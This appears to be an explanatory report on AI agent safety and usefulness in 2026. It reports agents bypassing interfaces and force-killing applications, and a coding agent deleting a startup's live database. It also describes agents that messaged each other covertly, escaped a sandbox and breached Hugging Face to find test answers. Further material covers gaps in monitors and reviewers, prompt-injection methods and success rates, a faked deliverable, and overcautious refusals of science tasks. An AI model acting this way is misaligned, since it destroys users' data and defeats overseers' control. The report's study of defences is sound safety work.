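The main scores in *OSWorld 2.0* measure only the result the user asked for, so some tasks also have separate checks for damage. In one task, an agent pushed a project to GitLab, a site for storing code, but the upload included a file with an API key, which lets anyone who has it use a service in the owner's name. In another, an agent noticed that only about 398 MB of disk space remained, but still downloaded 372 MB of audio files for a mixing job and ended up filling the disk. A script that checked only for the uploaded project or the finished mix would have missed both problems.

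The researchers also looked at how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 behaved when something got in their way. Across 216 trajectories, one per model for each of the 108 tasks, agents bypassed the visible interface in 72 (33%) and extracted information that the application did not display in 30 (14%). The table counts the bypasses by type, and one trajectory can include several:

| What the agent did | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
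|---|---|---|
| Changed the system's settings or environment | 6 | 35 |
| Forced an application to close | 11 | 12 |
| Reused a login session's credentials | 7 | 5 |
| Acted through a hidden API | 6 | 3 |
| Changed an application's internal data directly | 6 | 1 |
| At least one of these | 27 | 45 |

One agent met an unexpected prompt in LibreOffice, an office suite, and repeatedly killed the program, ignoring its warnings about recovering documents.

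The 33% figure does not measure how often agents cause harm. StateAct reads and writes application data directly by design, and performs better as a result. Whether a shortcut is overreach depends on whether the user would have agreed to it. Few people would mind an agent reading a total from a file instead of the screen, but many would object if it closed a program that held their unsaved work.

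### A deleted production database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 (Computing, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*). The company was down for 30 hours.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published an explanation by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated the deletion as a reasonable step. It used an access token, a stored key to Railway's API, that it had found on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process had made the broadest kind of token the easiest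 to create.

Railway kept data deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but it immediately erased data deleted through its API. The backups seemed to be gone too. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full, from separate disaster-recovery copies. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

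Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* takes its title from what the agent wrote when Crane asked it for an explanation. A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of what caused it. But if the agent did have rules against this, they were only text in its prompt, and the token still let it break them. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported a similar case from July 2025, when an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the program.

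### The Hugging Face incident

A larger incident began inside OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit security flaws. It ran them with reduced safeguards to see their full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to exchange messages, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They obtained limited private data there, and separately gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An internal research model did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

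No person directed the attack. The agents were trying to pass a test, part of which may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Many agents already had the right answer but kept working for days because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra work could not have raised their scores.

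Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and refused to join in. Another had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent took this as authorisation and continued.

OpenAI missed early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. After an outage on 4 July, security staff rebuilt the affected system without realising what the messages meant, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement, on 21 July, that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

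OpenAI did not run its usual monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, after using its investigation to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. An alert also wouldn't have helped unless someone had acted on it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published an independent one. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

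An agent filing expenses is unlikely to do anything like this, since OpenAI had asked these models to break into software and had removed some of their restraints. But an agent doing ordinary work may also look for other means when it can't finish a task by permitted ones. OpenAI later built a test of this, in which the model faces a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

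### Limiting what an agent can reach

The most dependable safeguard is to withhold access that the task doesn't need. A token limited to a test project could not have deleted PocketOS's live database, whatever the agent did. For computer use, Anthropic recommends a dedicated virtual machine with minimal privileges, no access to sensitive data such as login details, and a list of permitted websites. Cowork can run in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Using Cowork* describes this environment as separate from the user's computer and unable to reach the user's network.

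The drawback is that somebody has to set up the limits and keep changing them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new ability needs configuring and any task that requires the network breaks the isolation. The expenses agent, for example, needs the employee's mailbox and a login for the expenses site. A sandbox that blocked both would be safe, but the agent couldn't file the claim and the employee would have to do it by hand.

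GitHub Copilot sets its limits by application. GitHub says that Copilot asks for approval before it controls an application, that users can review or reset the list of applications they always allow, and that an organisation can turn the feature off. Approving a whole application takes few clicks but gives only coarse control. An employee who lets the agent use a browser to file expenses could also be letting it act on any other site where they are logged in, including their bank's.

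### Which steps should need approval?

Approval works best when it depends on what a step does in the world. On the expenses site, "Save draft" and "Submit" are both left clicks, so a rule about clicking would treat them the same. This is one way to divide up the expenses task:

| Step | Does the agent need approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox and read the receipts | No, once the employee has granted access | It changes nothing |
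| Add up the amounts in a new spreadsheet | No | The employee can delete the file |
| Log in to the expenses site | Once, at the start | The agent will act in the employee's name |
| Fill in the form and save a draft | No | Nobody acts on a draft |
| Decide whether to claim the minibar charge | It should ask | Only the employee or the company knows the answer |
| Submit the claim | Yes | The finance department may pay it |
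| Change the bank account for repayments | Yes, or the employee should do it | A mistake sends money to the wrong place |
| Delete the receipts from the mailbox afterwards | It shouldn't do this at all | The employee didn't ask for it |

If nothing unusual happens, the employee grants access at the start, answers one question and approves one submission. Asking before every action could mean a hundred requests for the same claim. The agent should ask for approval to submit after the draft is complete, and show the total, the list of charges and the attachments so that the employee can spot mistakes such as a hotel bill entered twice. The employee couldn't check the claim from a request that reads "Allow click at (640, 880)?"

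An agent that needs confirmation at midnight may have to wait until morning. OpenAI tries to reduce this delay in Codex, where GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions about minor points but waits for an answer on consequential decisions.

### How carefully do people read approval requests?

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, so they evidently read some things closely, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous.

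To test whether people pay attention to permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the command in an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the dangerous command appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other requests. Repeated requests seem to train people to click "approve", a problem that Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

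The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk, so the study probably underestimates how careful people are with their own work. But many users avoid approval requests. In Anthropic's usage data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

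People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that by about 750 sessions the share is over 40% and users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, up from 5%. Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy, in which users stop checking each action beforehand and instead step in when something goes wrong.

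That may be right, but the figures also have more ordinary explanations. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting the agent. An agent left to run also does more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which republishes the study, adds that some users may be changing the default setting to suit themselves. The figures don't measure whether people interrupted in time to prevent harm.

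### Review by a second model

In auto mode, Anthropic's alternative to constant permission requests, a second model reviews actions before they run. Reading files and editing code inside the project skip the review because they are harmless or easy to reverse. For everything else, the reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks an action, it considers the action again, this time reasoning in writing.

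The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. It also doesn't see the results of the tool calls, partly to keep out any instructions that an attacker has planted in them. Without those results, the reviewer can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent asks to cancel expense claim 4471, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number on the site or guessed it.

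When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it has to go back to the user. Anthropic measured both kinds of error in an early version:

| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

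The second stage makes auto mode usable by cutting false alarms from 85 to about four per thousand actions, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 52 dangerous actions tested all came from real sessions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. If an agent attempted ten such actions and the reviewer had a 17% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through 84% of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁰), so a reviewer can't replace limits on access.

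In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is called Auto-review. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes it as a separate agent that gives the final approval when an action reaches the boundary of what the main agent may do. OpenAI tested it on computer-use tasks that it had chosen because they tempt agents to misbehave. The figures are rates of bad outcomes:

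| Model | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Auto-review removed about four-fifths of Sol's bad outcomes but only a quarter of Astra's. Astra without a reviewer also did better than Sol with one, so improving the model made more difference here than adding a check. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the test contains, so the small gain for Astra could be chance. The few mistakes a careful model still makes may also be hard for a reviewer to recognise, as happened with StateAct's final checker.

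OpenAI deliberately chose difficult tasks, so an ordinary user should expect bad outcomes less often than the rates in the table. OpenAI also designed and ran the test. It reports rates of 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5, but it tested both without the protection of auto mode, so these figures don't show how safe Anthropic's products are.

### Should agents ask less often?

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

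The strongest evidence for this decision comes from the study of 1,053 testers. Anthropic tested auto mode on the same dangerous commands, and it blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both checks together would have stopped 943.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. A model also graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions.

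One argument against auto mode is that Anthropic compared it with people who mostly click "approve". Anthropic acknowledges that someone who checks every action carefully might lose safety by switching, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. A person who never sees the individual steps may also find it harder to judge the result. And if the reviewing model tends to miss a certain kind of problem, it will do so in every session that relies on it, whereas inattentive people will miss different things.

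The evidence supports dropping routine requests more than it supports dropping all requests. If people get worse at catching dangerous commands after 50 requests, they should do better with only three. But the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking less often isn't enough. A request to submit a claim or delete a database should look different from a routine one and describe what will happen if the user agrees.

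### Monitoring, logs, undo and a stop control

Auto mode and Auto-review work within one user's session, but OpenAI also monitors Astra across its service. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring covers all external use of Astra with tools and takes significant compute. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and can automatically stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues, while in the API the task stops. OpenAI admits that this sometimes interrupts legitimate work, so a company that files claims overnight through the API could find the job half done in the morning.

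In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, so the number of flags may not perfectly measure how much its behaviour improved.

Logs help people find out afterwards what an agent did. Administrators of Cowork's Team and Enterprise plans can send a record of its activity to their own security tools. If the expenses agent has misread hotel bills for a month, the record can help the finance department work out which claims to correct. It won't prevent the first mistake, and it is of little use unless someone reads it. It may also contain private information, which the company must protect.

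An undo function limits the damage from mistakes that every other check has missed. Railway's 48-hour delay uses some storage, and data that a customer does want to erase stays for two more days. These drawbacks are small compared with losing a company's records. Many actions can't be undone, however. An agent can't unsend an email, and deleting a leaked key from a repository doesn't help if somebody has already copied it. The owner has to cancel the key and issue a new one.

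Users also need a way to stop an agent, such as the command that turns off computer use in GitHub Copilot. This works if somebody is watching and the harm develops slowly enough. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and no one could reasonably have read the command, understood it and stopped the agent in that time. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay, which would have let Crane cancel the deletion the next day.

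## What happens when a web page or file contains instructions for the agent?

An employee asks an agent to summarise a web page about hotels in Leeds. At the bottom, in white text on a white background, somebody has added an instruction to forward the latest email from the bank to a certain address. The employee can't see the instruction, but an agent that reads the page's text can. If the agent treats it as part of the task, it will open the mailbox and forward the email.

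Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text in a page, file or message and wrongly treats it as an instruction. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database made a mistake on its own, but in prompt injection an outsider causes the mistake on purpose and can choose the most damaging one.

### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

A spreadsheet program keeps its commands separate from the contents of its cells, so typing "delete everything" into a cell deletes nothing. A language model has no such separation. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining prompt injection* that the model receives a single sequence of tokens, in which nothing sets the developer's instructions apart from other text. A harness can label a web page "untrusted", but the label is also just text, and it works only to the extent that the model has learned to follow it.

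The danger is greatest when an agent can read text written by strangers, reach private data and send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An email assistant usually has all three abilities, because it reads messages from anyone, has access to the user's mailbox and can send email. Taking any one away prevents an attacker from using the agent to steal private data, but an injected instruction could still make the agent delete files or write a misleading summary.

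### From a 2023 warning to live websites

At first, people mostly used prompt injection to get around the rules of chatbots they were using themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that a third party could inject instructions into a chatbot someone else was using, which they called indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, that text invisible to the user could change the chatbot's behaviour. They also described how attackers could deliver instructions through emails, shared code, images, or text that a user copies and pastes.

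Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted text to running a program sent by a stranger. They foresaw attacks on assistants that read email, access personal data and send messages. Such an assistant could also spread the attack by sending the injected text to other people, whose assistants would then read it.

Attackers now plant instructions for agents on real websites. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Criminals evidently consider agents worth targeting, though a planted page doesn't prove that any agent paid. That same month, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and traced all four attacks to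 one flaw. The targets included Anthropic's Chrome extension. One method was to poison an agent's memory, which can bring an injected instruction back in later sessions, after the user has closed the page it came from.

### How AgentDojo measures attacks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, team chat, travel and banking programs. It pairs these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. For example, the user might ask how many appointments they have today, while a planted message tells the agent to send the attacker a security code. A program then checks the final state of the accounts. The researchers didn't use a language model as the judge because the injected text might fool it too.

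The test measures how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes during one, and how often it carries out the attacker's task. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 47.7% of cases when the message addressed both the model and the user by name and presented the attacker's task as something to do first. Getting either name wrong cut the success rate to about 23%. In the team-chat tasks, the attack worked 92% of the time, probably because attackers controlled much of the text the tools returned.

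More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried to, so a low attack success rate can be a sign of incompetence. Researchers still use AgentDojo, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it contains more than 900 combinations of user task and attack.

### Attack rates in 2026

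Anthropic published detailed test results in September for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2. The safeguards in these tests include probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also include auto mode's review of the agent's actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attacks without these safeguards | Successful attacks with them |
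|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios | none |
| Operating a screen, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios |
| Coding, older attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, in 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, in 18 scenarios |
| Coding, newer attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, in 36 scenarios |

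The browser result is the most encouraging, with no successes in 1,100 attempts. But the attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the newer safeguards. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the coding test scenarios, then trained a stronger one for longer and on more varied attacks. The success rate against the same model with the same probes rose from about 2% to 13%. Real attackers would usually do worse, because they can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and 200 attempts might get them noticed.

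Many of the successful attacks worked on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than on Fable 5.1 itself. Anthropic's system passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a classifier suspects that it involves hacking. In the newer coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack went through the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly and resisted the attack each time. The safeguard against hacking therefore seems to have made the product easier to hijack, although the requests Fable 5.1 answered may have been easier cases, since the classifier had removed the most suspicious ones.

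Agents that operate a screen have become much better at resisting planted instructions since the start of the year. VentureBeat reports that a single attack attempt on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The comparable figure for Fable 5.1 is 2 of 14 scenarios, or 14%, though the attacker may have changed between the two tests.

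Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that compares companies' models using 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. For most models from other companies, the chance was between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without probes but with their usual classifiers and the switch to older models. Anthropic published this comparison, which excludes models that the competitors had attacked directly, because the attacks were often tailored to those models.

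Such scores can go out of date quickly. In July, The Decoder reported a score of 2.0% for Opus 5 on this benchmark after 15 attempts. The September version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Opus 5's score more than doubled.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 also failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content than when they came through the chat, where it rarely failed.

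### Why a 1% success rate is high

An attacker needs to succeed only once, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works. If attempts are independent, a 1% success rate per attempt gives the attacker a 10% chance of success after ten attempts, 50% after 69 and 87% after 200. To keep the risk over 200 attempts to 1%, the success rate per attempt could be no higher than about one in 20,000.

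Real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. With probes on, the older coding attacker succeeded in 0.39% of its attempts against Opus 5. The pass@k formula predicts that 200 attempts at that rate would break about 22 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 11. The overall rate therefore overstates the danger in most scenarios and understates it in a few. Even so, an attacker that succeeded only about once in 250 attempts broke more than a quarter of the scenarios by trying repeatedly.

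An attacker can also spread the attempts across many people. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, each read by an agent. If 1% of the agents obey it, ten people's messages leak, and each of them has received only one suspicious email.

### Training and detection

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions that don't come from the user or the developer. The falling attack rates suggest that models are getting better at this, but training offers no guarantee. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security organisation OWASP, calling it an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI.

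An agent that refused to follow any instructions it found in web pages or files would be safe from injection, but it would also fail many ordinary tasks. The ExpenseFlow workflow in OSWorld 2.0 requires the agent to follow a guide to the company's rules, and a coding agent often has to follow the set-up steps in a project's README. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer test, AgentDyn, that includes helpful third-party instructions for this reason.

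A separate detector can look for injected instructions before they reach the model, and the harness can then stop the agent or have it check with the user. Anthropic's probes prevented nearly four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1 in both coding tests. False alarms are the main drawback. The detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tried in 2024 flagged so much harmless text that the agent completed far fewer tasks. *StepGuard* tests guard models that check each tool call before it runs, and measures completed tasks as well as successful attacks. Both measures are needed because a guard that blocked every call would stop every attack but leave the agent unable to complete its tasks.

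### Confirmation and isolation

Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions works best when the injected action is unrelated to the user's request. An employee who asked for a summary of hotels has good reason to refuse when the agent asks to forward an email from the bank. Confirmation works less well when the attack changes a detail of something the user did request, such as the account number on a bill. It is also weakened by approval fatigue, in which users who see many confirmation requests start approving them without checking.

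An agent can also decide what it may do before it reads anything untrusted. In the version Debenedetti and colleagues tested, the model picks the tools that the user's request needs, and the harness withholds the others. If the request is to summarise some emails, the agent gets a tool for reading email but none for sending it, so an instruction to forward a message can't work. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%.

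This defence fails if the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases. One of AgentDojo's tasks is to pay a bill saved as a text file. The agent needs the payment tool for this, and an attacker who can plant text in the file can try to redirect the money. The defence also fails if the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. And if the user gives the agent several tasks in one session, an attacker could plant an instruction to wait for a task that gives the agent the tool the attack needs.

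CaMeL, a design that researchers from Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, goes further. One model writes a program for the whole task from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts details such as an amount or an address, but has no tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each detail came from and applies rules about how the agent may use it. In the bill example, the text in the file could supply an account number but not add a second payment. A rule could also require the user to approve any payment to an account that appears only in the file.

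This approach is less flexible because the planning model has to write its program before anyone has read the documents, which is difficult if the documents determine what to do next. For ExpenseFlow, the company's guide may require a manager's signature on claims over a certain amount. The program would need to allow for that step in advance, or the user would have to approve a change of plan. Strict rules about where details come from also lead to more requests for approval.

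Isolation can't protect the content the agent reads. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation, where one hotel's listing contains an instruction to always choose that hotel. The agent recommends the wrong hotel without taking any forbidden action or sending anything to a stranger, and the user has no obvious reason to doubt the recommendation.

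## How much real work do agents complete, and do they save time?

By July 2026 the best agent tested on real freelance projects could finish about one in six to a standard a client would pay for. That rate doesn't show whether people get more done with agents, which also depends on how long they spend checking the work and fixing failures. In a randomised trial in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced developers down. A second trial later that year suggested a modest time saving, but so many enthusiastic users stayed out of it that the researchers don't trust the result.

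### Freelance projects that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought the old work for an average of $41 a sample. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and about $600.

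An agent gets the client's brief and input files, and people compare the agent's work with the professional's. The work passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards.

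Three evaluators vote on each project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement. Because almost every project failed in the early tests, evaluators could agree about this often by chance. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus, the best agent at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% |
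| Claude Opus 4.6 in Cowork | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 15.8% |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The center added a computer-use tool to Claude Code and Codex. Each agent worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, such as Blender for 3D models and Audacity for sound. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, the center had a second agent play a demanding client. It opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the money ran out.

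Some of the sixfold rise since launch may therefore come from better test conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours. But the testers had already installed more software and set a much longer time limit when Opus 4.5 scored under 4%, so those changes can't explain most of the rise. The critic and larger budgets may have helped more. The budget was $30 per project at launch and $50 in July, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

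Fable 5's lead is also uncertain because the test is small. Its latest score of 15.8% is 38 of the 240 projects, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports an earlier score of 16.1%, based on the 218 projects evaluators could assess before the US government restricted access to the model. No scores appear to be public for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best agents in December could probably do better.

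An agent that completes 15.8% of the projects may save clients less than 15.8% of their money, because they also pay for its failed attempts. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 limit on every project, each accepted one would have cost $150 ÷ 0.158, or about $950, more than the average professional charged. Its actual spending was lower because most attempts did not reach the limit, but the calculation leaves out the cost of finding the 38 good deliverables among 240.

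The projects an agent completes may also be the cheap ones. Mazeika and colleagues capture this with a measure they call autoflation, the percentage by which the total price falls if clients always choose the cheapest acceptable work:

autoflation = 1 − (total of the cheapest acceptable prices ÷ total of the human prices)

The projects cost almost $144,000 in all. If an agent completed 38 projects worth $200 each and charged nothing, autoflation would be $7,600 ÷ $144,000, or about 5%.

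### A fake bathroom and an overgenerous judge

One client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model without textures, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not come from the 3D model. In another project, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring to fit a differently shaped stone. Its ring looked much better than those of earlier agents, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The center published three examples of Fable 5's work, and none would have been acceptable to a client.

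At launch, Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects and incomplete work in 35.7%, and some had both. The few successes were mostly in sound effects, separating vocals from music, logos, advertisements, report writing and data retrieval.

The center tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI agent that opened both sets of files and judged them as a client would. It adjusted the judge's threshold until the judge accepted about 3% of four older agents' work, the same share that the human evaluators had accepted. But on newer agents, the judge accepted far more than people did: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. People had therefore rejected at least about 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted.

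The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer compare versions of an agent. It failed as a measure of finished work because judging a project requires the same skills as doing it. The judge would have had to open the 3D file and inspect its geometry to catch the fake bathroom. The center's critic might share this weakness, since it is an AI agent too.

### Why longer projects weren't harder

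Agents succeed less often on software tasks that take people longer. On the freelance projects, however, their success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with project length. The Center for AI Safety explains that agents still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but can do in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

Brand and Burnham suggest that multimedia projects take people so long because they involve many fiddly details. Someone who spends sixty hours animating earbuds may therefore make many small adjustments and relatively few difficult decisions. Project length could still affect whether agents succeed within one type of work, such as 3D modelling, but GPT-5.5 completed only 15 projects and Opus 4.8 only 20, which is too few to tell.

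### Agents' Last Exam

People can judge whether a bathroom looks good, but they are slow and expensive, so *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses work that a program can grade. More than 250 experts helped develop its 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. Experts submitted past projects that had taken them days or weeks, and engineers turned these into tasks with files, software and scoring programs.

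Automatic grading limits which tasks can be included. "Design an RPG game with monsters" is too open-ended, but an agent can be asked to reproduce a particular game, since a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. Automatic grading makes results repeatable, but it leaves out much of the work in which clients pay someone for their taste or to decide what to make.

In the first results, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored below 50% on the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam and under 10% on the hardest, compared with 82% on Terminal-Bench. The average full pass rate on the hardest tier was below 1% across the agents tested. Overall, agents completed about one task in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. Sun and colleagues plan to add tasks and move some between the private and public sets, so scores from different months may cover different tasks.

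A model's score may also include another model's work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. A customer whose work triggers the same safeguards would also get the weaker model, but measuring Fable 5's own ability requires separating out those tasks.

Sun and colleagues took their fields from the US government's classification of occupations. Kan and colleagues criticise this choice because they think a test of the best models should concentrate on work valuable enough to justify the models' price, such as chip design and quantitative trading. Their own benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but a test that skips ordinary office work can't show how much of that work agents could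 do.

### GDPval and Epoch AI's own work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and each task takes a professional seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager prepares a quote for medical equipment from a price list and international standards. Experts compare the AI's result with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. By February 2026, they preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of cases and rated it equal in another 14%. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that the economic effects of AI were still muted when GPT-5.2 reached this level.

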